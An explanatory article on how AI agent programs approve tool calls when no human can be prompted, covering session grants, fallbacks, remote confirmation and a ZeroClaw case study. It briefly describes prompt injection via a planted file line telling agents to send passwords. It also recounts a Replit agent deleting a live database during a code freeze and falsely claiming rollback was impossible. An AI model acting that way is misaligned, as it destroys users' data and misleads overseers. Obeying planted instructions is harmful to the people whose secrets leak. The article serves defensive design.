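# Session-Wide Approval of AI Agent Tool Calls Where No Human Can Be Prompted

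## Tool approvals, and channels that cannot show a prompt

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. The model acts through tool calls, which are requests for the software to run something with given arguments, such as a shell command, a file write, or a message to a colleague. Some tool calls do damage when they go wrong, so many agent programs ask a person before running a risky one. This works well enough at a terminal, where somebody is watching the screen. It works badly for a job scheduled for three in the morning, and it doesn't work at all in some chat rooms, because the program cannot show the question there. Some programs handle this by letting one approval cover later calls for the rest of a session.

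Suppose a team of programmers has an agent in its group chat, and a team member, Ana, asks it to tidy the shared code repository (the folder that holds the team's code and its change history). Before moving anything, the agent needs to write one file listing the changes it plans. Several mechanisms that Ana can't see from the chat determine whether that file gets written.

### From request to action

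Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, describes the basic loop. The program sends the model the user's message and a list of the available tools with the arguments each one takes. The model replies with ordinary text or with a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments. The program runs the tool, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. This repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool. The model "never runs anything on its own". In Ana's case, its first request would name a file-writing tool, a path and the text of the list, but no file would be written until the program ran the tool.

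The approval gate is the check that decides, before a tool call runs, whether it runs, fails or needs someone's approval. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, users and administrators write rules to deny particular calls, ask for approval or allow them. The program checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and applies the first match, so a broad deny rule overrides a narrower allow rule. Anthropic points out that the program, not the model, enforces these rules. An instruction in the prompt influences which calls the model attempts but doesn't change which calls the program allows.

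A case from July 2025 shows why the distinction matters. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides, recounts how an agent on the coding platform Replit ran a destructive change against a live database during a code freeze. The user had declared the freeze repeatedly, in words. The agent held working credentials for the production database, no code stood between the two, and live records for about 1,200 executives and as many companies disappeared. (The agent then reported that a rollback was impossible, which was false. The restore worked.)

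Gates differ in what they stop for. According to Nous Research's *Security*, its Hermes Agent program compares each shell command with a list of dangerous patterns, such as recursive deletion or dropping a database table. Snowflake's Cortex Code allows most file edits but stops for a short list of sensitive files. Under its usual settings, OpenAI's Codex edits files inside the working folder freely but asks before editing files elsewhere or using the network. Ana's harmless list might therefore prompt a question in one program and go through silently in another. From here on, we assume that her team's gate asks about file writes.

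An approval gate also checks only the actions that pass through it. A script can delete files through its own library calls, which a list of forbidden shell commands doesn't catch. So when a request comes from a chat service, Hermes prompts for approval of the whole script before running it.

An agent can continue its task after an approver refuses a tool call. Letta's *Human-in-the-loop (HITL) tools*, the documentation of a platform for hosting agents, gives the example of a user who tells an agent to delete all test data. The agent requests the deletion and pauses. The approver refuses, explaining that only records older than 30 days should be deleted. The model receives the refusal as an error message containing that reason and makes a second request with a narrower query, which also pauses for approval.

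### The answers a person can give

The prompt in Hermes offers four choices, and most other programs offer similar ones. "Once" allows only the current call, which amounts to per-action confirmation. "Session" creates a session grant, which lets later matching calls run without a prompt until the session ends. "Always" saves the approval permanently. "Deny" blocks the call. Session grants and permanent approvals are both called standing grants, because they remain in effect after the call that prompted them.

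These labels don't separate how long an approval lasts from which later calls it covers. Programs differ on which calls are covered. In Hermes, a session approval covers the pattern that triggered the prompt, so approving one recursive delete also approves the next, even on a different folder. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes approving a type of action for the session. According to Snowflake's *Permission modes*, a session approval skips later prompts for the same tool in the same chat, but approval of a database statement covers only the statement shown, and a change of target triggers a new prompt. When Claude Code asks about the command that runs a project's tests, it might offer to stop asking about any command that begins the same way. It makes such an offer only where the prompt can show everything the approval would permit.

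How long an approval lasts can also vary within a single program. In Claude Code, a standing approval of file edits lasts until the session ends. But choosing "don't ask again" for a shell command saves the approval to a settings file, and it then applies to future sessions anywhere in that repository, with no end date.

The Agent Client Protocol is a shared standard for this exchange, connecting agents to code editors and other client programs. Agent Client Protocol's *Tool Calls* lists four kinds of answer: allow once, allow always, reject once and reject always. None applies specifically to the current session. "Always" means the client should remember the choice, but the definition doesn't specify for how long.

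### What a session is

Most people would take "for this session" to mean "until I'm finished here". Programs mean at least three different things by it.

A session can be a conversation, the lifetime of one running copy of a program, or a record on a server that exists whether or not anybody has a window open. Snowflake uses the first meaning, so a grant belongs to one chat. Anthropic's *Permission policies*, which covers agents that run on the company's own servers, uses the third. A session there can stop at a tool call and wait indefinitely for an answer, and its transcript stays until someone deletes it.

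Hermes has a switch that approves nearly everything, and its scope varies widely depending on how it is turned on. If a user types it into a chat, it covers only that chat. It survives a server restart, but on messaging services it ends when the user starts a new conversation. If it is set as a launch option, it covers all sessions of that process. The equivalent setting in the configuration file covers every chat and scheduled job under that user profile.

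Several people may also share a session. OpenClaw, an agent program that people reach through messaging services, puts all direct messages into one shared session by default and starts a new one at 4:00 each morning. OpenClaw's *Session Management* advises anyone whose agent serves several people to give them separate sessions, because otherwise one person's private messages become visible to another. This warning is about messages, but if a gate stored approvals under the same shared session, one person's approval would apply to everyone.

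Suppose Ana allows file writes "for this session". If the session is her thread, the grant ends when the tidying is done. If it is the process, the grant lasts until somebody restarts the bot, which could be weeks later. If it is a server record for the whole room, her colleague Tom can ask for something quite different tomorrow, and the agent will write files for him on Ana's approval.

### Three situations with no prompt

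A non-interactive channel is a route to the agent on which the gate cannot show a prompt and wait for the answer. The term covers situations that have little in common.

In the simplest of these channels, nobody is present to answer a prompt. A scheduled job starts at a set time. A build pipeline, the automated process that compiles and tests code after each change, starts when someone submits a change, and that person may have since left. Hermes also has a mode that takes one question on the command line, runs a single turn and exits. A prompt in any of these would not appear on any screen. The UT Austin slides conclude that approval exists in such systems only if the builder writes it.

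In other cases a person is present, but the gate cannot reach them on the channel they are using. Ana's chat could easily be like this. She and the agent could exchange messages, but the permission question would appear in a terminal on the machine where the agent runs, or nowhere. Chat can support approvals. Hermes posts the command into the chat and waits, five minutes by default, for a yes or a no. On the chat service Matrix, OpenClaw can add reactions to its message so that the approver can tap a tick or a cross. Developers have to build this support, and a channel without it is non-interactive however many people are in it. The same channel can also be interactive for some programs and not for others. Hermes treats requests through its programming interface as unattended unless the program at the other end can display an approval request and send back the answer.

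A prompt in a chat also raises the question of who may answer it. Claude Code's channels feature connects a running session to services such as Telegram or Discord and can forward permission prompts there. Anthropic's *Channels reference* limits forwarding to channels with a trusted path back to known senders. Anthropic warns elsewhere that anyone whose replies the channel accepts can approve tool calls. The approver, the person entitled to grant or refuse permission, need not be the person who gave the agent its task. Ana, for example, may be allowed to request a tidy-up but not to approve changes to the repository.

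In the remaining situation, the caller is another agent or program, which answers the approval request in place of a person. ADK-Rust's *adk-acp 0.8.2*, a software library, lets one agent start another, such as Claude Code or Codex, and approve or deny its requests through a callback, which is code that runs on each request. AgentOS, a system for running agents, can also answer by a fixed policy, and Rivet's *Approvals* gives "allow all" as the default. The Agent Client Protocol permits clients to answer automatically according to the user's settings. An automatic "allow once" takes the same form in the protocol's messages as a human one, so the working agent's program may be unable to tell them apart.

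### What the program can do instead

The gate must still do something with the call. A fallback is whatever the program does when a call needs approval and nobody can be asked. There are five in use:

- It can refuse. The call doesn't run, and the model gets an error and may look for another way. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* gives this as the default when no approval screen is available.
- It can run the call as though someone had approved it.
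- It can wait, for minutes or without limit, with the task at a standstill.
- It can ask on another channel, for instance by sending Ana's question to a maintainer's phone.
- It can consult an automated reviewer, a model or classifier separate from the working agent that judges the call in place of a person.

Programs combine these. A program that puts a time limit on a prompt waits for an answer, then refuses the call if none comes. An automated reviewer may settle the clear cases and pass the doubtful ones to a person, but if nobody is available, the program still needs a way to handle the doubtful ones.

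The gate checks for a standing grant before using any of the five fallbacks. If an earlier approval matches the call, the gate doesn't need to ask, so it never reaches the fallback. In Hermes, a scheduled job whose fallback is refusal will still run a dangerous command if the user once saved an "always" approval for that kind of command. With a suitable grant, the same ordering would let Ana's file through in a chat that can't display a prompt.

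### Instructions from the wrong source

Many tool calls, unlike those described so far, don't come from anything the user wanted. Some come from prompt injection, which is text in a page, file or message that the agent reads and wrongly treats as an instruction. The model receives Ana's request and the contents of the repository in the same conversation. If an outsider has planted a sentence in one of those files telling any agent that reads it to send the project's passwords somewhere, the model may comply, and the resulting call reaches the gate in the same form as any other. A person who saw the call might notice that tidying doesn't involve sending passwords, but if a grant is broad enough to match the call, nobody sees it. Snowflake keeps a few tools outside standing grants for this reason. For example, running code inside a web page always brings up a prompt, so that a hostile page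 can't exploit the approval of a harmless first call.

In a group chat, it is harder to tell which text is the instruction. One policy in Anthropic's hosted service has the server evaluate each call partly by what the user has asked for. The server determines this only from user messages, not from fetched pages or tool results. But if a developer's application passes on other people's text as user messages, as a bot that forwards everything in Ana's chat does, the server treats their requests as the developer's own and can allow a call because of them. Anthropic recommends mandatory confirmation for any tool that these people shouldn't be able to use without review.

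### Permission and reach

Approval determines whether a call may run, but does not by itself limit what the call can touch once it is running. A sandbox is a set of limits that the operating system or network enforces on a running tool. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* treats the two as separate settings. The sandbox mode determines what Codex can technically do, and the approval policy determines when it must ask. By default, on a user's own machine, Codex has no network access and can write only in the current workspace, where the folder that holds the repository's history stays read-only. A user can turn off every prompt and keep these limits in place. For build pipelines, OpenAI lists a combination in which Codex never asks and can only read files, so Ana's list would fail there without a prompt.

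The two controls sometimes interact, and how they do so depends on the program. In Codex, an approval can let a command run outside the sandbox, so a careless approval can give the agent more access. In AgentOS, approving a permission request gives the agent no file or network access beyond what the virtual machine already has. Hermes skips its check for dangerous commands when the agent works inside certain containers (isolated environments with their own files), on the reasoning that the container protects the host machine.

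A sandboxed tool with no network access could not send the team's passwords anywhere, whatever instructions the model read in a planted file and whatever Ana had approved. The sandbox is little help against a bad tidy-up, because the agent needs write access to the repository to do the job. The UT Austin slides illustrate this with a program that publishes students' marks, where the operating system has no way to check whether a mark is correct.

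## How a session grant lets a tool call run

ZeroClaw is an open-source agent program that people run on their own machines and use from a terminal or from chat services such as Telegram, Discord and Slack. It was first released on 13 February 2026. Its approval gate is worth studying because the code is short, the tests show what a grant does, and the developers have changed their policy on what a chat message can trigger. At first, tool calls that came from a chat ran without an approval prompt. A change in late February let people approve tools by typing commands into the chat. Version 0.6.9, the last stable release before a large restructuring in April, blocks a call that needs approval if the channel has no approval prompt.

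It is safer to treat these three as separate designs than as steps in one history. The February change builds on the first version and even keeps one of its outdated comments, but the gate in 0.6.9 contains nothing from February, neither approval by chat command nor the list of approvers. The developers may have removed the February code, or it may never have reached the branch that became the release. Releasebot's *ZeroClaw Release Notes* (2026) mention an earlier "bulk revert" that removed a WeChat integration and other code, but they don't identify the other code.

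In all of them, the operator (whoever installs and configures the agent) chooses an autonomy level. At the read-only level, the agent can read but not change anything. At the full level, the gate never prompts for approval. The default level, supervised, lies between these two and is the only one where session grants have an effect.

### A gate that chat messages never reached

The first version of the gate came in a change titled *feat(approval): interactive approval workflow for supervised mode*, which added a check to the loop that runs tool calls. When a call needed approval at the terminal, the program printed the tool's name and a summary of the arguments, and offered three answers. "Yes" ran the call. "Always" ran it and created a session grant for that tool. "No" blocked it, and the model received "Denied by user" in place of the tool's output. Any other answer counted as a no. A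 session lasted for one run of the terminal program, which built the gate when it started and kept it until it exited.

Outside the terminal, the same check approved calls automatically. The developers noted in a comment that they supported interactive approval only on the command line for now. This fallback was oddly lenient compared with the check at the terminal, where a mistyped letter was enough to block a call.

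Tool calls from chat messages never reached the approval gate. The function that handled the messages started the tool loop without a gate, and the loop checked approvals only if it had one. Whether the gate is bypassed or approves calls automatically, the agent writes its list of planned changes and starts moving files without asking Ana. The gate logged each decision with the time, the tool, a summary of the arguments and the channel, so an automatic approval would have left an entry, but a call that bypassed the gate left nothing in that log.

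The change came with 15 tests, but none could have caught this because they all exercise the approval code in isolation, and none sends a chat message through the whole loop. One test records an approved command from Telegram and checks that the log entry names the channel, although the running program never made such an entry. An operator who chose the supervised level would reasonably have expected it to cover chat as well, but it did not cover approvals there.

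### Approving a tool by chat command

ZeroClaw's *feat: harden non-CLI approval governance and runtime policy sync* (CLI means command-line interface), whose documentation is dated 25 February 2026, let people in a chat approve tools by typing a command instead of answering a prompt. The command names a tool, and they can type it whether or not the agent has tried to use that tool yet. Typing `/approve file_write` grants approval in one step. They can also approve in two steps, by typing `/approve-request file_write`, which creates a pending request with a short identifier, and then `/approve-confirm` followed by that identifier to complete it.

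A plain sentence in English or Chinese, such as "approve tool shell", can also grant approval. By default it does so immediately. The operator can make such sentences create a pending request instead, or turn them off, everywhere or for one chat service. The documentation recommends immediate approval for private chats and gives a team chat on Discord as an example of where to require confirmation.

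Each pending request records the user, channel and chat it came from, and only that user can confirm it, from the same chat and within 30 minutes. In the tests, Alice requests the shell tool, which runs commands on the machine, from a Telegram chat. Confirmation fails when Bob tries it, and when Alice tries it from Discord or a different Telegram chat. The request stays pending after these failed attempts, so Bob can't cancel it by guessing. Once Alice confirms it from the original chat, nobody can use its identifier again.

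A session grant keeps almost none of that detail from the request. The function that creates the grant takes only the tool's name and adds it to a set. The version the program saves to its settings file contains just as little information.

| | Pending request | Session grant | Saved grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | name | name | name |
| Arguments | none | none | none |
| Sender | the person who made it | none | none |
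| Place | one chat on one channel | none | none |
| End | 30 minutes after its creation | when the program stops or someone revokes it | when someone revokes it |

The request contains no arguments either. It has an optional free-text field for a reason, but nothing that identifies a file or a command. So even when Alice confirms, with all the checks on who is confirming and where in force, she is approving a tool rather than a particular use of it. Those checks stop Bob from completing Alice's request, but once the grant exists, nothing in it distinguishes a call the agent makes for Bob from one it makes for her.

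How widely such a grant applies depends on how many channels share a gate. ZeroClaw starts all its configured chat services in one process, and the February tests put requests from Telegram and Discord into the same gate. The gate separates them only by the sender and place recorded in each request. This design suggests that all chat channels share one gate, though the tests never use a grant from one service on another. If the channels do share a gate, Ana's approval of file writes in the team's Telegram chat also covers Tom when he writes to the agent on Discord. Starting a new conversation probably wouldn't remove the grant, because the `/new` command clears one sender's history, according to the documentation, and the grant isn't tied to a sender.

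### The saved form

Both routes to approval by command also save the approval. The program adds the tool to the auto-approve list in its settings file, which names the tools that never need approval. The grant therefore survives restarts and has no end date, even though it looks like an answer for the current chat. It also carries over to the terminal, because a gate built for the terminal starts from the same list.

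In the February code, saving a grant also deletes the tool from the always-ask list, which names the tools that the operator wants to be asked about every time, whatever anyone has approved before. The gate checks this list before the auto-approve list, so without the deletion the tool would still need approval and the chat command would seem to do nothing. One test starts with shell on the always-ask list and applies a saved grant, after which the gate lets shell calls through without asking. The always-ask list was checked first to keep an ordinary approval from overriding the operator's rule, but here an approval deletes the rule. Revoking the grant later doesn't restore it.

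The settings include a list of people who may approve tools from a chat. The list starts out empty, which in this code lets anyone whose messages the channel accepts approve tools, rather than nobody. The developers explain in a comment that existing installations should keep working as before. That is a fair reason for the default in an upgrade, but a poor one in a new installation in a busy chat room. With the default settings, any accepted member of Ana's chat could type `/approve shell` and permanently lift a restriction that the operator had set.

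In the operator's list, the entry `telegram:alice` admits Alice only on Telegram, `telegram:*` admits anyone the Telegram channel accepts, and `alice` admits a sender with that name on any service. Including the service name is safer where different people might have the same username on different services.

In the two-step route, only the person who made a request can confirm it, so the second step lets that person reconsider but doesn't add a second person's opinion. If the list names only the team's maintainer, Ana can't file a request for the maintainer to confirm. She has to ask in some other way, and the maintainer then has to issue the grant personally, for everyone.

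### Why the model doesn't see the command

In the February design, the program searches each incoming message for approval commands before the model receives anything. If it finds one, it checks the approver list and carries out the command in ordinary code. According to the documentation, this is because the model could otherwise give itself permissions through tool calls.

The program handles commands first and takes approvals only from accepted senders' messages. A prompt injection in one of the repository's files therefore can't get the model to approve the shell tool and then use it, which it could do if approval were another tool. The model can still write a reply that asks Ana to type `/approve shell`, and if she does, the program will accept the approval.

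### The decision order in release 0.6.9

ZeroClaw later divided its code into more than a dozen separate packages, and 0.6.9 was the last stable release before that. It has a smaller gate than the February design, in one version for the terminal and another for chat channels, which this release treats as non-interactive. The two versions share the following order. ZeroClaw looks up the name of the tool and stops at the first line that applies:

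```
autonomy level is full             -> pass
autonomy level is read-only        -> no prompt; another check blocks the call
tool is on the always-ask list     -> ask or refuse
tool is shell, and the channel
    is non-interactive             -> pass to the shell tool's own rules
tool is on the auto-approve list   -> pass
tool is on the session list        -> pass
otherwise                          -> ask or refuse
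```

"Pass" means only that this gate lets the call through. "Ask or refuse" means that the terminal version prompts the user and the version for non-interactive channels refuses the call. An asterisk on the always-ask or auto-approve list stands for every tool.

The gate checks for full autonomy first, so an always-ask list has no effect at that level, even though the developers' comment on the list reads "always_ask overrides everything". An operator who raises the level to full to stop prompts for one tool also stops the prompts for all the others.

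At the supervised level, the always-ask list takes precedence over every kind of approval. In the tests, the shell tool is on that list and receives an "always" answer, but the next shell call still needs approval. In the February design, by contrast, a grant removed the tool from the list. In 0.6.9, the two configured lists don't change after the program builds the gate, and only the session list can grow.

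Of the seven lines, the one about the shell tool makes an exception for chat channels, where nobody can answer a prompt. At the terminal, a request to list the files in a folder brings up a prompt unless someone has already approved the shell tool. On a chat channel, the same request skips the gate. The gate checks only the tool's name, not the command, so it can't tell a harmless listing from a recursive delete. If it refused every shell call from a chat, even the harmless ones would fail. The exception leaves the decision to the shell tool, which has its own list of permitted commands and assesses the risk of the command itself. Safety in a chat therefore depends on how well the operator has written the command rules. An operator who would rather refuse all shell calls in chats can put shell on the always-ask list, which comes earlier in the order.

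The tests also include a group, labelled as guarding against a past regression, that checks that tools on the default auto-approve list still work on non-interactive channels. One of these tests covers the weather lookup tool. Apparently the gate, or an earlier form of it, had been blocking weather lookups.

Unlike a forecast, Ana's list of planned changes needs `file_write`, which is on neither configured list in the tests. The call in her chat therefore reaches the last line of the check, and the program refuses it. The operator could add `file_write` to the auto-approve list in advance, but the agent could then write files for anyone in any channel without asking for approval. The only other way to let the call run is a session grant.

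### "Always" for test.txt

The project's own tests show what a session grant stores. The case has been there since the first version, and it runs as follows:

1. The test builds a gate at the supervised level, with `file_write` on neither configured list.
2. It asks whether a call to `file_write` needs approval, and the gate answers that it does.
3. It records an answer of "always" for a call to `file_write` whose argument is the path `test.txt`.
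4. It asks about `file_write` again, and the gate answers that the tool no longer needs approval.

The test in the last step can't check the path, because the function that makes the decision accepts only a tool name. When the gate recorded the answer in the third step, it put the string `file_write` on the session list and dropped the path. Later writes to `test.txt`, `budget.xlsx` or the script that builds the team's software all pass this gate, regardless of the file's content.

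The prompt's option, "Always for file_write", describes the grant accurately. But the line above it shows `path: test.txt`, and someone thinking about that one file could easily take "always" to mean always for this file. As we saw earlier, Cortex Code prompts again when the target of a database statement changes, which a gate can only do if it stores the target.

ZeroClaw keeps the path in its log. The entry for the "always" answer includes the summary `path: test.txt`, the time and the channel, but has no field for the person who answered. The first version of the program logged only calls that needed approval, so its log would show the approved write to `test.txt` but none of the later writes that ran under the grant.

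A second test repeats the case on the non-interactive version of the gate, with Telegram as the channel. It gives the same result, which shows that a session grant works where nobody can be prompted. But release 0.6.9 provides no ordinary way to make a grant on a non-interactive channel. Each version of the gate starts with an empty session list, so an "always" at the terminal doesn't carry over to the chat. In the chat, the program refuses a call that needs approval without offering "always" as a choice. The test therefore has to insert that answer by hand, and in a comment beside it the developers suppose that a real one might come from an earlier run in which the tool had somehow received automatic approval.

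### Checks outside the gate

A write that passes the gate may still fail. The first release already had protection against writes outside the agent's working folder and against changes to system folders. ZeroClaw's *The security model*, which documents the program as of June 2026, lists these and several more:

- Each chat channel has a list of accepted users, and the program drops a message from anyone else before the agent sees it.
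- With the default settings, the file tools reject any path outside the working folder.
- A separate list of forbidden paths, which includes system settings and the folder that holds a user's login keys, applies even if the operator lifts the working-folder limit.
- The operator can hide a tool from chat channels, and the model then never learns that the tool exists.
- The operator can demand a one-time code before each file write. This is off by default.
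- Where the operating system supports it, a sandbox confines the running tool to the working folder.

Before the shell tool runs a command, the program also checks it against lists of permitted and forbidden commands and looks for dangerous options.

So after an "always" for `test.txt`, the agent still could not overwrite Ana's login keys, because they are on the forbidden list. It could overwrite the team's build script if the script is in the working folder and nobody has turned on one-time codes. Apart from the one-time code, these checks concern who is writing to the agent and which folders it may touch, and they do not distinguish `test.txt` from other files in the same folder.

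How much a grant for file writes allows therefore depends on how much the working folder contains. When a code editor opens a session through the Agent Client Protocol, it can name a folder as it connects, and writes are limited to that folder for the rest of the session. Even if the gate has stored only a tool name, the grant lets the agent change little in a folder of draft notes, but far more in one that holds the whole repository. At the full level the folder limit no longer applies, and only the forbidden paths and the sandbox restrict writes.

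### Later releases put the prompt in the chat

Version 0.6.9 refused tool calls on non-interactive channels, and since April 2026 the developers have been making those channels interactive. Release 0.7.3, on 19 April, added buttons to Telegram for approving or denying a tool call. Release 0.7.4, on 1 May, added approval requests to Discord, Slack, Signal, Matrix and WhatsApp.

ZeroClaw's *Autonomy Levels* describes the result as of June. A file write inside the working folder counts as medium risk, so the program prompts for approval in the chat where the conversation began. It blocks a write outside the folder without asking. On Discord, Signal, Matrix and WhatsApp, the prompt contains a short code, which the approver sends back with "approve", "deny" or "always". If nobody replies within the time limit, two minutes on most channels, the program denies the request. Approval log entries now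 include the user's name, which the 0.6.9 log lacked. Since release 0.8.3, on 15 July, the operator can also send the request to a channel outside the conversation, so the maintainer could see Ana's request without being in her chat.

The unit of approval has changed much less. The operator's lists of tools to approve automatically or ask about every time still contain only tool names. ZeroClaw's *Module approval*, the reference page for the gate's code, still describes a session-wide list built from "always" answers. In 0.6.9, someone had to insert such an answer into a chat channel's session list by hand, as the test did, but Ana can now add one by replying to a prompt with a single word.

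## The case for refusing or waiting when nobody has confirmed

ZeroClaw's developers decided to treat an unanswered prompt as a no, on the view that silence isn't consent. If a call matters enough to need a person's approval and nobody has given it, the program should refuse the call, hold it, or ask someone on another channel.

An operator who sets a tool to "ask" could have chosen "allow" but didn't. If the program runs the call anyway because nobody is there to answer, it has in effect changed the setting to "allow" whenever nobody is watching.

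The gate also can't infer anything about the call from silence. The maintainer of Ana's repository might be asleep, might never have received the message, or might have read it and wanted to look more closely at the files first. The gate can't distinguish these cases, and the maintainer hasn't agreed in any of them. Counting silence as a yes also gives some of the decision to whoever controls the timing, since a request at three in the morning is more likely to go unanswered, and so be approved, than the same request at noon.

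Wrongly approving a call can also do more harm than wrongly refusing it. A wrong refusal usually just delays the call until morning, but by then a wrongly approved call may already have emailed 300 customers or deleted the only copy of a database. For this reason, the UT Austin lecture's rule for people who build unattended systems is never to treat an unavailable operator as implied permission. For emergencies, the lecture allows a "break-glass" path, which is an override with stronger identity checks, more logging and a review afterwards.

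This argument has exceptions. If the job at three in the morning is to renew an expiring security certificate, a refusal may take the website down. If the gate refuses an edit to the build script after the agent has moved half the repository's files, the code no longer builds. Sessions that OpenClaw runs through a plug-in called ACPX have no terminal for permission prompts, so the operator chooses between `fail`, which aborts at the first call that would need a prompt, and `deny`, which refuses that call and continues where possible. An agent that continues may find a safer route or do more damage. Neither setting puts back the files that the agent has already moved, so if a job will need approval, the agent should ask for it before changing anything.

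### What programs do when nobody answers

OpenClaw's main fallback setting, `askFallback`, applies to shell commands and has three values. With `deny`, the command doesn't run. With `allowlist`, it runs only if it matches the operator's list of permitted commands. With `full`, the fallback adds no limit of its own.

Under the `on-miss` asking policy, the middle value, `allowlist`, has the same effect as `deny`. OpenClaw prompts only for commands that aren't on the list, so any command that reaches the fallback is unlisted, and `allowlist` blocks it. The two values differ mainly when the operator has chosen a prompt for every command.

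OpenClaw's defaults have changed between versions. The documentation for an older release listed running without prompts as the default on the host machine, with `full` as the matching fallback, but elsewhere it gave `deny` as the default. By June 2026, the documentation said that leaving the setting out means `deny`. `full` has also become more restrictive, since in June it let the command run, whereas now an allowlist restriction still applies.

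Refusal by default protects only operators who have turned prompts on. According to OpenClaw, the current defaults outside a sandbox permit every command and raise no ordinary prompts, and a program that doesn't prompt never reaches its fallback.

Lango's *Approval System* describes the opposite choice for containers and build pipelines, where the agent program's "headless provider" approves every request and logs a warning. This component never handles requests from remote peers, so an outsider's agent can't get automatic approval. Lango also denies a request if no component can handle it, or if the input at a terminal prompt ends before anyone answers. The log entry is useful when the action is reversible, because someone can find a bad file edit the next day and restore the old version. For an email, it only records when the message went out.

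agentOS allows everything by default, and Rivet neither announces nor saves the requests that a policy answers automatically. A developer who sets up a program to listen for permission requests but forgets to change the policy to `ask` will therefore receive none, and may conclude that the agent hasn't made any. The virtual machine's own limits still apply, so the default is easier to defend for files inside the machine than for messages that leave it. Rivet recommends `reject_all` for unattended work that should stop when in doubt.

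Anthropic's hosted agents can instead wait for approval. Under the `always_ask` policy, each confirmation must name the one call it answers. The default policy depends on trust in the tool's supplier rather than on how much harm a call could do. Tools that arrive through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting outside tools to agents, require approval by default, so that a tool newly added to a connected server doesn't run unreviewed. Anthropic's built-in tools, which include a shell, run without approval unless the developer changes the policy.

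| Program and setting | What happens to the call | Default? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, `deny` | refused | yes, but prompts are off by default |
| OpenClaw, `allowlist` | runs if the operator's list permits it | no |
| OpenClaw, `full` | runs, within any limits already in force | no |
| Lango, headless provider | runs, with a warning in the log | intended for containers and pipelines |
| Lango, no provider available | refused | yes |
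| agentOS, `allow_all` | runs, with no record | yes |
| agentOS, `reject_all` | refused, with no record | no |
| agentOS, `ask` | waits | no |
| Anthropic, `always_ask` | waits | for MCP tools only |

If the agent waits, the answer may come very late. An agentOS request under `ask` has no expiry of its own, and the general safety limit on the surrounding process is about 24.8 days. A person could therefore approve a request three weeks after it was made, when the repository has already changed.

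### Confirming one call from somewhere else

Remote confirmation tries to get a real answer without requiring anyone to sit at the machine. Suppose Ana's agent has finished the tidy-up in its own copy of the repository and now needs to publish the result to the team's server. Only the maintainer may allow that, and the maintainer is on a train. A careful system would proceed as follows:

1. It freezes the call. Before asking anyone, the program works out the complete action, including the command, its arguments and the folder it will run in.
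2. It gives the frozen call an identifier. In OpenClaw, an approval typed into a chat has to quote the identifier of a request that is actually pending, so an invented one achieves nothing.
3. It notifies an approver. OpenClaw can forward the prompt to Slack, Telegram or another chat service.
4. It waits, up to a limit. OpenClaw's requests expire after 30 minutes by default. If someone cancels the task in the meantime, a late approval can't restart it.
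5. When the answer comes back, it checks that nothing relevant has changed.
6. It runs the call once and marks the approval as used.

The third step depends on what the approver can see. A bare command is hard to judge on a phone, so OpenClaw lets a tool attach a summary of the people or resources affected. For an email, the summary might give the number of recipients, some of their addresses and whether they are outside the organisation. The summary is for display only and does not grant any permissions.

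OpenClaw's "allow once" is a working example of the freezing and checking. According to OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO*, which introduces a newer approval mode, an approval for a command on a connected machine covers the prepared command, its arguments, its working directory and the session. The June release rejected the run if the agent changed any of these after the request. The current release discards the change and runs the stored version. Either way, the altered command doesn't run on the maintainer's approval. Rejection seems better if the agent changed the command to fix a mistake, since the stored version still contains the mistake.

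A command can stay the same while the file it runs changes. If the maintainer approves `bash publish.sh` and somebody edits `publish.sh` during the wait, the approved command now does something else. OpenClaw makes a best-effort attempt to tie the approval to the script's contents, and denies the run if they have changed. If it can't identify exactly one local file behind such a command, it refuses to run the command even with approval.

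The UT Austin lecture extends the check to the state of the world. Its example program publishes a quiz. The prepared action lists the course, quiz, students, opening and closing times, and a fingerprint of the questions, along with preconditions, such as that no student has attempted the quiz yet. The program then computes a digest of the whole record, a short value that changes if any part of the record changes. The approval contains this digest, the approver's verified identity, the time of issue, an expiry 15 minutes later, and a random number that the program will accept only once.

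Just before execution, the program recomputes the digest and tests the preconditions. Suppose an approver approves the release of marks for 120 students and one mark then changes. The digest no longer matches, so the program has to stop and prepare a new request. In Ana's case, a precondition could record the latest change on the shared server. If Tom adds a change while the maintainer is reading, the publishing command stays the same, so a check on only the command and its files could let it through, but the precondition would catch the new change.

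OpenClaw's 30-minute limit applies to how long a request for approval can stay open, while the lecture's 15-minute limit applies to how long an approval remains valid, which matters when the program is slow to act on it.

Some programs apply "once" less strictly. If an agent in Lango repeats an approved action within the same turn, Lango reuses the approval instead of prompting again, ignoring differences classed as irrelevant, such as the number of results in a web search. This spares the approver identical prompts when an agent retries a failed call, but a tool that sends messages could send two on one approval. Lango likewise blocks an identical retry of a refused action in that turn, so an agent can't get approval by asking until the approver gives in.

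### The standard for asking on a second device

Companies that handle payments and identity have a similar problem, because a customer may be unable to give consent on the device where it is needed. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) sets out a standard solution, usually called CIBA. It separates the device where someone uses a service, such as a petrol pump or a bank teller's computer, from the device where they give consent, often a phone.

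The service sends a request to an identity provider, the organisation that verifies who the customer is. The provider immediately returns an identifier and an expiry time, which is 120 seconds in the standard's example, and contacts the customer's phone. The service can check back at intervals or wait for the provider to notify it. If the customer agrees, the provider issues tokens, the credentials that give the service access, and the identifier stops working. A refusal and an expiry produce different error codes, but neither produces a token. Under CIBA, the service therefore gets no access if the customer doesn't respond, even in settings where a delay keeps the customer waiting at a till.

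The request can include a short message that appears on both devices, so the customer can match the question on the phone to the transaction at the till. The message is optional in the standard, but ConnectID (2026), an Australian identity service, requires it in its own version of the rules and uses it to state the purpose in readable text.

CIBA handles asking the customer for approval better than it handles freezing the call to be approved. The customer's consent yields an access token, which the service can generally use for anything within the token's scope until it expires. This makes consent closer to a short standing grant than to approval of one call. The specification by Fernandez and colleagues permits additional parameters in the request, so a developer could include the digest of a frozen call, but the agent program would still have to compare digests before running anything.

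One of the standard's protections also works poorly for unattended jobs. To stop strangers from sending requests to a customer's phone, a provider can require a secret code that the customer supplies each time and the service must not store. An unattended job has nobody to supply the code. The standard allows a provider to exempt some services, but the job then needs another safeguard against unwanted requests.

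### Forty calls at six minutes each

If a job makes 40 calls that need approval, one after another, and each approval takes 6 minutes from notification to answer, waiting adds 4 hours. At 20 seconds a request, the maintainer spends only about 13 minutes of that time reading, but is interrupted 40 times.

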